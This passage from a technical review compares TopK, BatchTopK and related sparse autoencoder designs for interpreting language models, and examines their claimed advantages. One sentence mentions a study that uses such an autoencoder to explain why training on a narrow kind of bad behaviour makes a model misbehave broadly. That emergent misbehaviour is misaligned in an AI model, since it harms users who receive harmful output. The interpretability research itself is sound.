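Putting the 16-million-unit autoencoder's reconstructions back into GPT-4 raised its prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. On an older measure, the autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. That measure compares the reconstructions with replacing the whole residual stream by zeros, which damages the model so badly that even a poor autoencoder gets a high score. The 10 percent figure is a much better indication of how much the reconstructions miss. Part of the gap may be due to incomplete training, because the team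 lacked the computing power to train this autoencoder until its error stopped improving.

### Overfitting to k

Makhzani and Frey's αk rule, which keeps extra units after training, had slightly improved classification. Gao and colleagues tested how keeping extra units affects reconstruction. They trained autoencoders with one value of k and then kept a different number of units, k′. Reconstruction error continued to fall when k′ was slightly above k, but rose substantially as k′ increased further. The language model's predictions worsened less than reconstruction did.

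The researchers call this a kind of overfitting to k. During training, the activations below the cut-off never enter the reconstruction, so they aren't trained to combine with those above it. If several units respond to the same part of an input, adding their contributions will overshoot. A classifier can learn to give such units less weight, but the decoder adds each one in full. This may be why Makhzani and Frey could keep two or three times as many units without harm.

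To reduce the problem, the researchers trained with two values of k at once. Their Multi-TopK loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8,

where L(k) is the squared error when k units are active. With k = 32, the autoencoder has to reconstruct each input from 32 units and again from 128, and the second error counts one eighth as much. This was enough to make the error improve steadily as k′ increased, at every value they tried. However, the autoencoder was slightly worse at k = 32 than one trained for that value alone.

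Multi-TopK would let people train one autoencoder and choose the sparsity later, but because of the loss in quality, the researchers recommended training several instead. They dropped these experiments from the version of the paper published at ICLR in 2025.

After training, they also tried replacing TopK with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active units vary between tokens. The threshold worked as well as TopK at or below the L0 used in training, but did worse above it unless the autoencoder was trained with Multi-TopK.

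### The same k for every token

The first limitation Gao and colleagues list is that TopK makes every token use exactly k units, which is probably not ideal. They would have preferred to fix only the average number of units per token, as BatchTopK later did. Their results suggest a reason to let the number vary, since tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are present once the model has read more text. With a fixed k, a simple token near the start gets as many units as a complicated one near the end.

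The researchers also note that many units, especially in GPT-4, were active on text with no single clear theme. All the training passages were 64 tokens long, which may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

### TopK autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI used the same recipe again for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training an autoencoder with 2.1 million units on the base version of GPT-4o. The researchers set k to 64 and kept the AuxK settings of 512 dead units and a weight of 1/32. They used the autoencoder to study why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly.

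TopK autoencoders can also be small and quick to train. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained one at each of six stages in the training of a Japanese and English language model. Each had 32,768 units with k = 32 and took about an hour to train on two graphics processors. At first, the units responded to apparently random fragments of text. Later, many responded to a particular word in one language, and by the end more of them responded to a concept in both languages. The researchers judged by hand whether 100 units per stage represented words or concepts, so this part of the result is somewhat subjective.

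Other researchers have applied the design beyond text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained more than 520 TopK autoencoders on models that control robots from images and written instructions. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) trained one on Walrus, a model that simulates the motion of fluids and other continuous materials. Both papers used an auxiliary loss for dead units. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also used one, but added it only periodically.

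Some recent versions again use one weight matrix for both the encoder and decoder, as the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder did. The robot autoencoders do this, and so does *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which states that sharing the weights makes training more stable and features more coherent. The selection rule varies too. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models, the encoder ranks activations by absolute value, so a strongly negative one can be among the k selected unless a ReLU removes it.

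### Language models with TopK built in

If an autoencoder has no unit for some concept, the language model may not represent that concept, or the autoencoder may have missed it. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity by making the language model sparse. They applied TopK with k = 64 to the output of every layer except the last two, so researchers can study the model's units without training an autoencoder.

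They introduced the limit gradually, multiplying activations outside the top 64 by a factor that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20 percent of training. Makhzani and Frey had instead lowered k itself, which silenced more and more units completely.

Units in the sparse models responded more selectively to tokens, and amplifying a unit associated with work made the model write about work. Sparsity itself partly explains the selectivity, since a unit that is zero on most tokens can't spread its activity evenly over the vocabulary.

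Sparsity also made the models less capable. These are the results for the largest pair, with 24 layers and 2,048 units per layer:

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage (percent correct) | 38.81 | 35.11 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions (percent correct) | 64.06 | 32.62 |
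| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues (percent correct) | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science questions (percent correct) | 25.40 | 27.80 |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not materially harm performance, but the results in the table contradict this. Guessing gives about 25 percent on the last three tests, so the TopK model lost most of the ordinary model's ability on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Extra width didn't make up for this loss. An ordinary model with half the width had almost the same perplexity as the large TopK model, 11.76, but scored 56.27 percent on ARC-Easy.

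In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a language model's weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They also used a milder form of activation sparsity, keeping only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at many points in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

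Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, apply TopK only in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Their main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP units, eight of which are active on any token.

To measure how interpretable the units were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 of them, then use each description to predict which new passages would activate the unit. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 66.7 percent for one with the same number of units. Guessing would give 50 percent. Sparsity therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, at least in this small model.

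Dead units reappeared as the layers grew wider. With k = 8, the main model had 3.5 percent dead units and a model with twice as many total units had 22.9 percent, even though the researchers reset inactive units every 1,000 steps.

Because the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the sparse model can also be used to test whether TopK autoencoders recover those vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the third layer's outputs, with the correct number of units and the correct k. It reconstructed the outputs with a normalised error of only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest atom was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match and random atoms would give about 0.24.

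A transcoder, which has the same TopK architecture but predicts the MLP's output from its input, did better: its atoms had an average similarity of 0.709. The autoencoder is trained only on the MLP's output, a sum that many different sets of atoms can reproduce almost equally well. The transcoder is also trained on the input that determines which units are active, which provides more information about which vectors belong together.

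## BatchTopK and other ways to share a budget of active units

TopK gives every input exactly k active units. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to fix only the average, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found a simple way to do so in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of n inputs, they keep the n × k largest activations across the whole batch and set the rest to zero. Some inputs can then have more than k active units and others fewer, while the batch average stays at k. They kept most of the rest of the TopK design, including the AuxK loss for dead units.

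### Ranking the whole table

The earlier example had these activations for four units on four inputs. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the eight in bold:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | **9** | **8** | **7** | 0.4 |
| x2 | **6** | **5** | **4.5** | 0.3 |
| x3 | **5.5** | **3** | 2 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Inputs x1 and x2 get three units each, x3 gets two and x4 gets none. Unit 3, which was never active under selection by row, is now active on two inputs. Unit 4 is still never active, because its largest activation is 0.6.

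Each of the three selection rules amounts to a set of thresholds, and we can compare the rules by their reconstruction error. Suppose the four atoms are orthonormal and all four activations together would reconstruct each input exactly.

| Rule | Smallest activation kept | Active units on x1, x2, x3, x4 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per input (k-sparse, TopK) | 8, 5, 3 and 0.9 for the four inputs | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 74.5 |
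| Two per unit (the 2015 quota) | 6, 5, 4.5 and 0.4 for the four units | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 45.8 |
| Eight per batch (BatchTopK) | 3 for every input and unit | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 7.1 |

Under these assumptions, dropping an activation of size z adds z² to the error, so with eight active units, keeping the eight largest activations in the whole table minimizes the error. The advantage is less certain with real dictionaries, whose atoms overlap. Like TopK, BatchTopK can select two similar atoms when one would be enough.

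The rule also favors inputs with large activations. If the activations on x4 were ten times larger, all four would be among the top eight, even though their relative sizes would be the same. TopK would keep the same two units in both cases. An input with a long vector may therefore get more units than a complicated input with a short one, unless researchers rescale the inputs first.

### A fixed threshold after training

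During training, an input's active units depend on the rest of its batch. For example, in a batch with three copies of x1, x3 would get no units, because the copies of x1 have more than eight activations above 5.5. This dependence would be awkward after training, because the description of a word would change with the unrelated text processed beside it.

Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule after training with a fixed threshold θ. They run the autoencoder on a number of batches, record the smallest positive activation that survives in each, and take the average:

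θ = average over batches of min{zᵢⱼ : zᵢⱼ > 0},

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j on input i after selection. The table above gives 3. If a second batch gave 2.6, θ would be 2.8. From then on, the autoencoder keeps every activation of at least θ and sets the others to zero, which is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every unit. Input x3 then always gets units 1 and 2, even when it is encoded alone.

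The average number of active units is only approximately k after training, because nothing enforces it any longer. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *SoftSAE*, using a threshold estimated from a running average during training. With k = 160, BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B used an average of 150.6 units. For those trained on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, a target of 140 led to an average of 152.8. The CLIP autoencoders were trained on one set of images and tested on another, which may explain the excess. The cause of the shortfall on Gemma is less clear.

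This drift can distort comparisons. On CLIP with k = 140, BatchTopK explained 94.3 percent of the variance with 153 active units, while TopK explained 93.3 percent with 140. TopK reached 95.5 percent with 180 units, so with 153 it would probably have explained about 94 percent. Most of BatchTopK's lead thus comes from its extra units. On Gemma, BatchTopK matched or slightly beat TopK with 3 to 6 percent fewer units. Both comparisons suggest that BatchTopK has a small advantage in reconstruction when the two methods use the same number of active units.

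### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual streams of two language models. The autoencoders had between 3,072 and 24,576 units for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and 16,384 units for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096, with k set to 16, 32 or 64.

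Like Gao and colleagues, they measured reconstruction error and the damage to the language model's predictions. BatchTopK did better than TopK on both measures for both models, with few exceptions across the dictionary sizes they tried.

The comparison with JumpReLU was mixed. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each unit, and its training loss penalizes every active unit. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and preserved the model's predictions better at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower reconstruction error throughout, but it preserved the predictions better only at k = 16. JumpReLU preserved them better with 32 or 64 active units. The prediction test is arguably more important, since it gives more weight to errors that affect what the model does.

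BatchTopK is easier to set up than JumpReLU. To get JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16, 32 and 64 active units, Bussmann and colleagues had to find three different penalty weights for each language model. With BatchTopK they only had to choose k. TopK already had this advantage over penalties, so BatchTopK's contribution was to keep it while letting the number of active units vary between inputs.

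One BatchTopK autoencoder used a single unit on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few units were mainly the marker at the start of each text, which is easy to reconstruct because its activation vector is always the same. Bussmann and colleagues give this marker as an example of why a fixed k wastes units. However, most of the improvement must come from differences among ordinary tokens, because the marker frees so few units. If a 128-token text has one marker, using one unit for it instead of 32 frees 31 units for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a unit each.

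They did not test whether people could interpret the units. They expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK units because the designs are so similar, which is plausible but still needs testing.

### One shared threshold or one for each unit

BatchTopK resembles the quota that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2015. Both use a batch of inputs to determine how large an activation must be to be kept. The quota sets this threshold separately for each unit, so each is active on the same share of inputs. BatchTopK sets one threshold for all units and doesn't control how often any of them is active.

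A separate threshold for each unit protects weak units. In the example, unit 4 keeps its two strongest responses under the quota. Under BatchTopK, it competes with every other unit on every input and can die, as it can under TopK, so BatchTopK still needs AuxK.

A shared threshold is also easier to estimate. With a batch of 100 images, Makhzani and Frey set each unit's threshold from only 100 activations. With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 units and k = 32, BatchTopK selects 131,072 activations from about 50 million, so its threshold should vary much less from batch to batch.

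After training, Makhzani and Frey dropped the threshold and used every positive activation, which suited their classifier, while Bussmann and colleagues kept it because they wanted a sparse description of each token.

Bussmann and colleagues cite the 2013 k-sparse paper as a source of TopK, but not the 2015 winner-take-all paper. They present BatchTopK as a relaxation of TopK, which is enough to explain its origin. A design much closer to the winner-take-all quota appeared around the same time.

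### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde treats choosing active units as a resource allocation problem. A batch has B tokens, an autoencoder has F units, and at most M of the B × F token-unit pairs may be active. The goal is to choose the pairs that minimize reconstruction error. This is too hard to solve exactly, so Ayonrinde assumes that larger activations matter more, and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. Every atom has length 1, so an activation's size equals the size of its contribution to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde acknowledges that a small activation can still be important if the language model is especially sensitive to it.

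These designs differ in how they limit the token-unit pairs. TopK keeps k units for each token. Feature Choice keeps m tokens for each unit, which is the 2015 quota with a number instead of a percentage. Mutual Choice limits only the total number of pairs, so it keeps the largest activations across all tokens and units. Ayonrinde describes BatchTopK as concurrent work that is closely analogous to Mutual Choice.

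Like Bussmann and colleagues, Ayonrinde cites the 2013 paper but not the 2015 one. The names come from research on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In some of these models each token chooses its experts, and in others each expert chooses its tokens, which keeps all the experts in use. Ayonrinde thus seems to have arrived at the quota through this research and not the 2015 paper, but for much the same reason as Makhzani and Frey.

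Feature Choice improves on the 2015 design by giving units different quotas. In GPT-2 autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues, Ayonrinde found that a few units were active very often and most were active rarely. Their frequencies closely followed a Zipf distribution, the pattern also found in the frequencies of words. The quota of the unit with rank i is therefore

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α,

with α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. Suppose there are 6,144 units and 1,536 tokens in a batch, and 0.8 percent of the activations survive. With equal quotas, every unit would be active on about 12 tokens. With the Zipf quotas, the first unit is active on more than 1,400, the hundredth on about 100, the thousandth on 11 and the last on one.

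Equal quotas did much worse in Ayonrinde's experiments, recovering over 10 percent less of the language model's performance. This is good evidence against using the equal quotas of 2015, at least for language models.

The Zipf quotas require knowing which units should be active often, so Ayonrinde first trains a Mutual Choice autoencoder, then fine-tunes it with Feature Choice. The first phase uses AuxK and a second auxiliary loss for "dying" units. A unit is dying if it is among the least active quarter of units and is active less than 60 percent as often as the Zipf curve predicts. Like AuxK, the second loss trains these units on the remaining reconstruction error, but it starts before they are completely inactive.

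### No dead units

Ayonrinde's most striking claim is that Feature Choice reliably avoids dead units even in very large autoencoders:

| Design | Dead, 6,000 units | Dead, 16 million units | Dead, 34 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 9.0% | over 90% | – |
| Improved ReLU with resampling | 5.1% | – | 64.7% |
| TopK with AuxK | 0.0% | 7.0% | – |
| Feature Choice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

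The figures for the large autoencoders are hard to accept. The experiments Ayonrinde describes use GPT-2 Small and between 3,072 and 24,576 units, and the paper gives no details of Feature Choice runs with 16 or 34 million units. The other figures in those columns come from Gao and colleagues and from Anthropic, who worked with much larger language models. The figure of over 90 percent is also in doubt, since Gao and colleagues reported up to 90 percent dead units for TopK without any remedies. At 6,000 units, the only size for which Ayonrinde describes comparable training, TopK had no dead units either.

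Batch size is another difficulty. If a token has 32 active units on average, a batch needs more than a million tokens for each of 34 million units to be active once. Ayonrinde's usual batch had 1,536 tokens. Ayonrinde notes that batches must be large enough for each unit to be active every few batches, but this becomes very hard to do at the sizes where dead units are most troublesome.

A quota also keeps the count of dead units low almost by definition, because it makes each unit active on its best tokens even if the unit contributes little there. A low count therefore doesn't show that the units have learned anything useful. The results on GPT-2 Small are more encouraging, since Feature Choice preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. However, Ayonrinde did not tune the settings extensively, and 10,000 steps at the usual batch size cover only about 15 million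 tokens, compared with the billion that Bussmann and colleagues used.

Gao and colleagues had found that TopK autoencoders overfit to their training value of k. Ayonrinde found that Mutual Choice reconstructions stayed useful over a wider range of k than those of TopK. Under Mutual Choice, the same token can have different numbers of active units in different batches, so the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct it from more units and from fewer.

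### Predicting how many units an input needs

BatchTopK lets the number of active units vary, but only with the sizes of the activations. Stępień and colleagues argue that size is a poor guide, since several large activations may be redundant. In the earlier three-atom example, atom 2 had an activation of 8 only because it resembled atom 1, and a shared threshold of 6 would have kept both.

In SoftSAE, a small neural network reads the input and predicts its number of active units, k̂, anywhere from zero to twice the target average k. The difficulty is in training this network. Ordinary top-k selection changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to show whether a slightly larger k̂ would help. Stępień and colleagues therefore use a soft version during most of training:

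1. Compute the activations and the predicted k̂, which need not be a whole number.
2. Give each unit a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 for the largest activations and close to 0 for the rest, so that the weights add up to k̂.
3. Multiply the activations by their weights and reconstruct the input.
4. Adjust all the parameters to reduce the squared error plus a penalty that grows when the average k̂ exceeds k.

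Soft weights let the autoencoder pass information through units whose weights are tiny but not zero. For the last part of training, Stępień and colleagues therefore freeze the small network and switch to ordinary TopK, with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

The predictions look sensible. Photographs of a single object on a plain background, often a bird, got the fewest units, while pictures containing text or several objects got the most. Blurring or removing parts of a complicated picture lowered k̂. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it less, perhaps because the network treated the sharp edges as information.

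But the predictions did not improve reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B with a target of 320 units, SoftSAE and BatchTopK both used an average of 302, and SoftSAE explained 92.0 percent of the variance while BatchTopK explained 92.8 percent. SoftSAE also took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the others. Its results on tests of feature quality varied with k. A network trained to allocate units thus reduced error no better than a single threshold, which is a point in favour of the simpler rule.

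In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activations, and converted its prediction into a k between 20 and 320. For Pythia-70M, the smallest of eight models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. A small neural network raised this only to 0.74, so the activations seem to encode complexity largely linearly.

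Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other designs, including BatchTopK, at equal sparsity. Their main experiments used only the last token of each passage, which gave 250,000 training vectors. A standard benchmark trains the same kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. AdaptiveK may have done better because it learns faster from little data, and its training differs from the others' in more than the choice of k. There is also no strong reason to expect text that a reader finds complicated to need more units at its last token, which may be a full stop.

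A third approach derives the number of active units from the length of the input vector. If the active atoms are nearly orthogonal and have length 1, the sum of their squared activations should roughly equal the input's squared length. *top-AFA*, the design in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), uses a relation like this to decide how many units to keep, which removes the need to choose k. On GPT-2 it matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK.

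Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which units with rare but very large activations crowd out steadier ones. Their method keeps the budget but limits which units are eligible for it. It scores every unit on the whole batch, puts only the highest-scoring ones in a pool, and applies BatchTopK within the pool.

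Oozeer and colleagues' explanation for their main score doesn't work. The score is a unit's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. They write that a unit active at 10 on half of the inputs scores higher than one active at 100 on 5 percent. But with 1,000 inputs, the sums of squares are 50,000 and 500,000, so the rare, strong unit scores higher. Another of their four scores omits the square root, so it ranks the units identically. Small pools improved some measures on Pythia-160M, though it is unclear why, and BatchTopK remained best at reconstruction. They also built artificial data to demonstrate the lottery, but BatchTopK explained about 99 percent of the variance there and their own method trained poorly, so the lottery remains a hypothesis.

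### Budgets as assumptions about text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) ask what a selection rule assumes about the data. They use the standard sparse coding result that minimising squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable code for an input. The penalty corresponds to a prior, which is how probable each code is before one sees the input.

Under the TopK prior, exactly K units are active, every set of K units is equally likely, and each active unit's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. Under the BatchTopK prior, the number of active units is drawn from a distribution whose average is K. Given that number, the set of active units and their values are distributed as in TopK. The JumpReLU prior is the same as the BatchTopK prior, except that the average is not fixed in advance.

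One step of the derivation is questionable. Lubana and colleagues write the BatchTopK prior as

P ∝ exp(−λ × |L0 − K|) for each input,

which makes an input with five units too few as improbable as one with five too many. A limit on the average doesn't imply this. It implies a constant price for each active unit, or P ∝ exp(−λ × L0), which is the form they derive for JumpReLU. The corrected version makes the relationship between the two designs clearer: with JumpReLU the researcher sets the price and finds out the average, and with BatchTopK the researcher sets the average and the price follows.

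Lubana and colleagues' main criticism, which applies to all these designs, is that each prior treats the tokens of a text as independent, with the same distribution of L0 at every position. They tested this on two language models by measuring how many directions the activation vectors spread over at each position. The number rose steadily through a text, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions. A context of 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in the next vector.

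A fixed budget has a drawback when the activations become this rich, because K atoms can reproduce variation in at most K directions. If nearby inputs vary in more directions than that, an accurate autoencoder must use different units for some of those inputs, so two very similar vectors can get different descriptions.

This is a stronger argument against TopK than against BatchTopK. A TopK autoencoder can't use more units late in a text. BatchTopK's prior doesn't include such an increase, but its threshold allows one, and the data can override the prior. The independence assumption is harder to avoid because both designs encode each token without reference to earlier ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes the related criticism that reconstructing one token at a time favours surface-level features.

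Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, keep BatchTopK but let its active units carry over from one token to the next. Each unit j has a state h that fades at its own learned rate:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t),

where aⱼ(t) is the unit's activation on token t after BatchTopK, and λⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The decoder uses the states instead of the activations. If λⱼ is 0.9, a single activation of 10 gives a state of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, so a unit for the topic of a passage can keep contributing without being selected again.

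With an average of 20 newly selected units per token, these autoencoders reconstructed Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B activations about as well as the strongest alternatives. The comparison slightly favors them, since the decoder can also use states kept from earlier tokens. But when Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states per token, the error stayed within the range of ordinary autoencoders. After training, most units' states faded quickly, while a small group's lasted for many tokens.

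## The claimed advantages compared and tested

Papers on both generations of designs claim four advantages: users can set the sparsity directly, training is simple and fast, units stay in use, and the features are better than those of rival methods. These claims changed little between 2013 and 2024, but researchers changed how they measured the advantages.

| Claim | Measure, 2013 to 2015 | Measure, 2024 | Later findings |
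|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity is set directly | Active units per input, or active inputs per unit | Active units per token, exact or on average | True, but a k that is too low gives wrong features |
| Training is simple and fast | Operations in each training step | Training runs needed to reach a chosen L0 | Fewer runs to reach an L0, but finding a good L0 still takes several |
| Units stay in use | No count of dead units | Share of dead units | Current remedies work, but many living units contribute little |
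| Features are better | Classification error | Reconstruction, probing and explanations | Better reconstruction than ReLU, mixed results elsewhere |

### Setting the sparsity directly

In 2013, Makhzani and Frey wrote that tuning k made their method suitable for a wide variety of data, and in 2015 they added that a winner-take-all autoencoder could target any sparsity rate. Gao et al. and Bussmann et al. claimed the same advantage over sparsity penalties in 2024.

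TopK uses the intended number of units by construction. BatchTopK is less exact after training. Stępień and colleagues tested it at five target sparsity levels on CLIP and found that it used 3 to 9 percent more units than intended.

Choosing the value of k is harder. The 2013 results already depended heavily on it. On NORB, the error was 8.6 percent at the best setting, k = 150, but 9.5 percent at k = 75 and 10.4 percent at k = 200, worse than dropout. Makhzani and Frey could find the best k by checking classification error on labelled images. Interpretability researchers usually have no labels for the features they are looking for, and reconstruction error is little help because it keeps falling as k rises.

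In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when k doesn't match the data. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial activations made from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features active at a time. With k set to 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. With k set to 18, many units were still correct, but others mixed several features. With k set to 5, every unit was a mixture.

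The cause is the training objective. Suppose that feature B only ever appears together with feature A, that both have strength 1 and orthogonal directions, and that the autoencoder can use only one unit per input. With the correct atoms, it loses one feature whenever both are present. If B's atom instead points halfway between A and B, the autoencoder can use A's atom when A is alone and the halfway atom when both are present. It then reconstructs every input exactly, even though its dictionary is wrong.

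With the 50 features and an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder again had a lower squared error (2.73) than one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features (4.88). In a smaller experiment with five features, two of them active on average, they started training from the correct dictionary and set the L0 to 1.8. Training moved the atoms away from that dictionary. If two features tended to appear together, the atom for one gained a positive component of the other, and if they tended not to appear together, it gained a negative one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

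They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs have more than k features. The proof assumes orthogonal features, tied weights, TopK selection and no offsets, so it fits the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder more closely than the BatchTopK autoencoders in their experiments. It only partly explains the experimental results, because it predicts positive mixing between any two features that compete for one of the k places. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The proof's lack of offsets probably explains the difference, since an offset can absorb the average contribution of unselected features.

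To look for the right L0 in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured how well a few units could detect known concepts in more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 for both models, but most public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

They also propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms to test the choice of L0 without labels. If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they become more alike. In the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the correct L0. On one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the test is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one.

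Experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso weaken the case for setting L0 directly. In the artificial data, the L0 of JumpReLU autoencoders tended to settle near the correct value over a wide range of penalty weights, whereas BatchTopK uses whatever value the researcher chooses. On Gemma, JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK in the classification tasks when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that BatchTopK's single threshold can be too low for some units and too high for others. They did not train ordinary TopK autoencoders but expect them to have the same problems.

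However, it is unclear whether an L0 of 200 suits every purpose. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that lower values often made units easier for people to interpret, while some tests of whether units separate concepts gave better results at values above 400. They recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. There is strong evidence that a very low L0 damages the features, but no particular value has strong support.

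### Simple and fast training

In 2013 the alternatives to the k-sparse autoencoder were orthogonal matching pursuit, which finds sparse codes, and two methods for updating the dictionary. The method of optimal directions inverts a matrix in every round, and K-SVD performs a singular value decomposition, a computationally intensive matrix factorisation, for every atom. Makhzani and Frey pointed out that a k-sparse autoencoder needs only matrix multiplication and sorting. In 2015 they described winner-take-all training as only marginally slower than training a standard autoencoder.

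By 2024, the main alternative to TopK autoencoders, an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, also encoded each input in one pass. Gao et al. and Bussmann et al. therefore emphasised easier tuning rather than speed.

The 2013 claim about speed has held up well against matching pursuit, which made training take about twelve times as long in Chanin's 2025 test on a language model. K-SVD would be even less practical, because with 32,768 atoms each round would need 32,768 factorisations.

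Later practice also supports the claim about tuning. For each combination of layer, size and design, Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640. They could set these values directly for the TopK designs but could miss them with the penalty designs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives reliable training as one reason for choosing TopK.

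Researchers who don't know the right L0 still have to train several autoencoders and compare them, so TopK partly replaces the search for a penalty weight with a search for k. The similarity test in *Sparse but Wrong* also requires training several autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to adjust L0 automatically during a single run, which worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

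Other settings also still have to be chosen. Gao and colleagues found that the largest usable learning rate varies inversely with the square root of the number of units, so quadrupling the units halves it. The number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of units. Since the computation per token also grows with n, doubling the units roughly triples the total computation.

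Most of the benefit comes early in training, at least for autoencoders of moderate size. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 units at several points during training on 500 million tokens. On many tests, both designs had achieved most of their final performance after 50 million tokens. Both can therefore be trained with less compute, so this isn't an advantage of TopK over ReLU.

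### Keeping units in use

To prevent dead units, Makhzani and Frey lowered k during training in their 2013 paper and gave each unit a quota of activations in their 2015 paper. They claimed that each method trained every unit, even when few were active. Gao and colleagues claimed only that transpose initialisation and AuxK left few units dead.

Equal quotas work badly for language models because they force units for rare features to activate on unrelated tokens. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 units, with 32 active on an average token, and trains on batches of 4,096 tokens. Each batch then has 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 activations, or four per unit. If a feature is present on one token in a million, about 99.6 percent of batches don't contain it, but its unit still activates on four tokens in each. Over a million tokens, the unit would activate about 977 times and only one of those tokens would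 contain the feature, so it would train almost entirely on unrelated tokens.

A larger batch doesn't help, because the quota grows with it and an equal share is always one token in 1,024. The unit could stay inactive on the wrong tokens only if its weighted input were negative on all of them, making its ReLU output zero, and the quota does nothing to cause this. The problem was much smaller for handwritten digits, where a pen stroke might appear in several percent of the images and a quota of 5 percent was reasonable.

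The quota is also too small for common features. Sun and colleagues studied units active on more than 10 percent of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training faults. A unit active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens would need about 410 to 2,048 places in each batch, but an equal quota would give it four.

At least some of these frequently active units represent something real. Sun and colleagues removed their directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer frequently active units. Removing the directions of the same number of less active units did not have this effect. Some of the frequently active units tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Others affected the language model's certainty about the next token, which Sun and colleagues confirmed by removing those units' directions and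 measuring the change.

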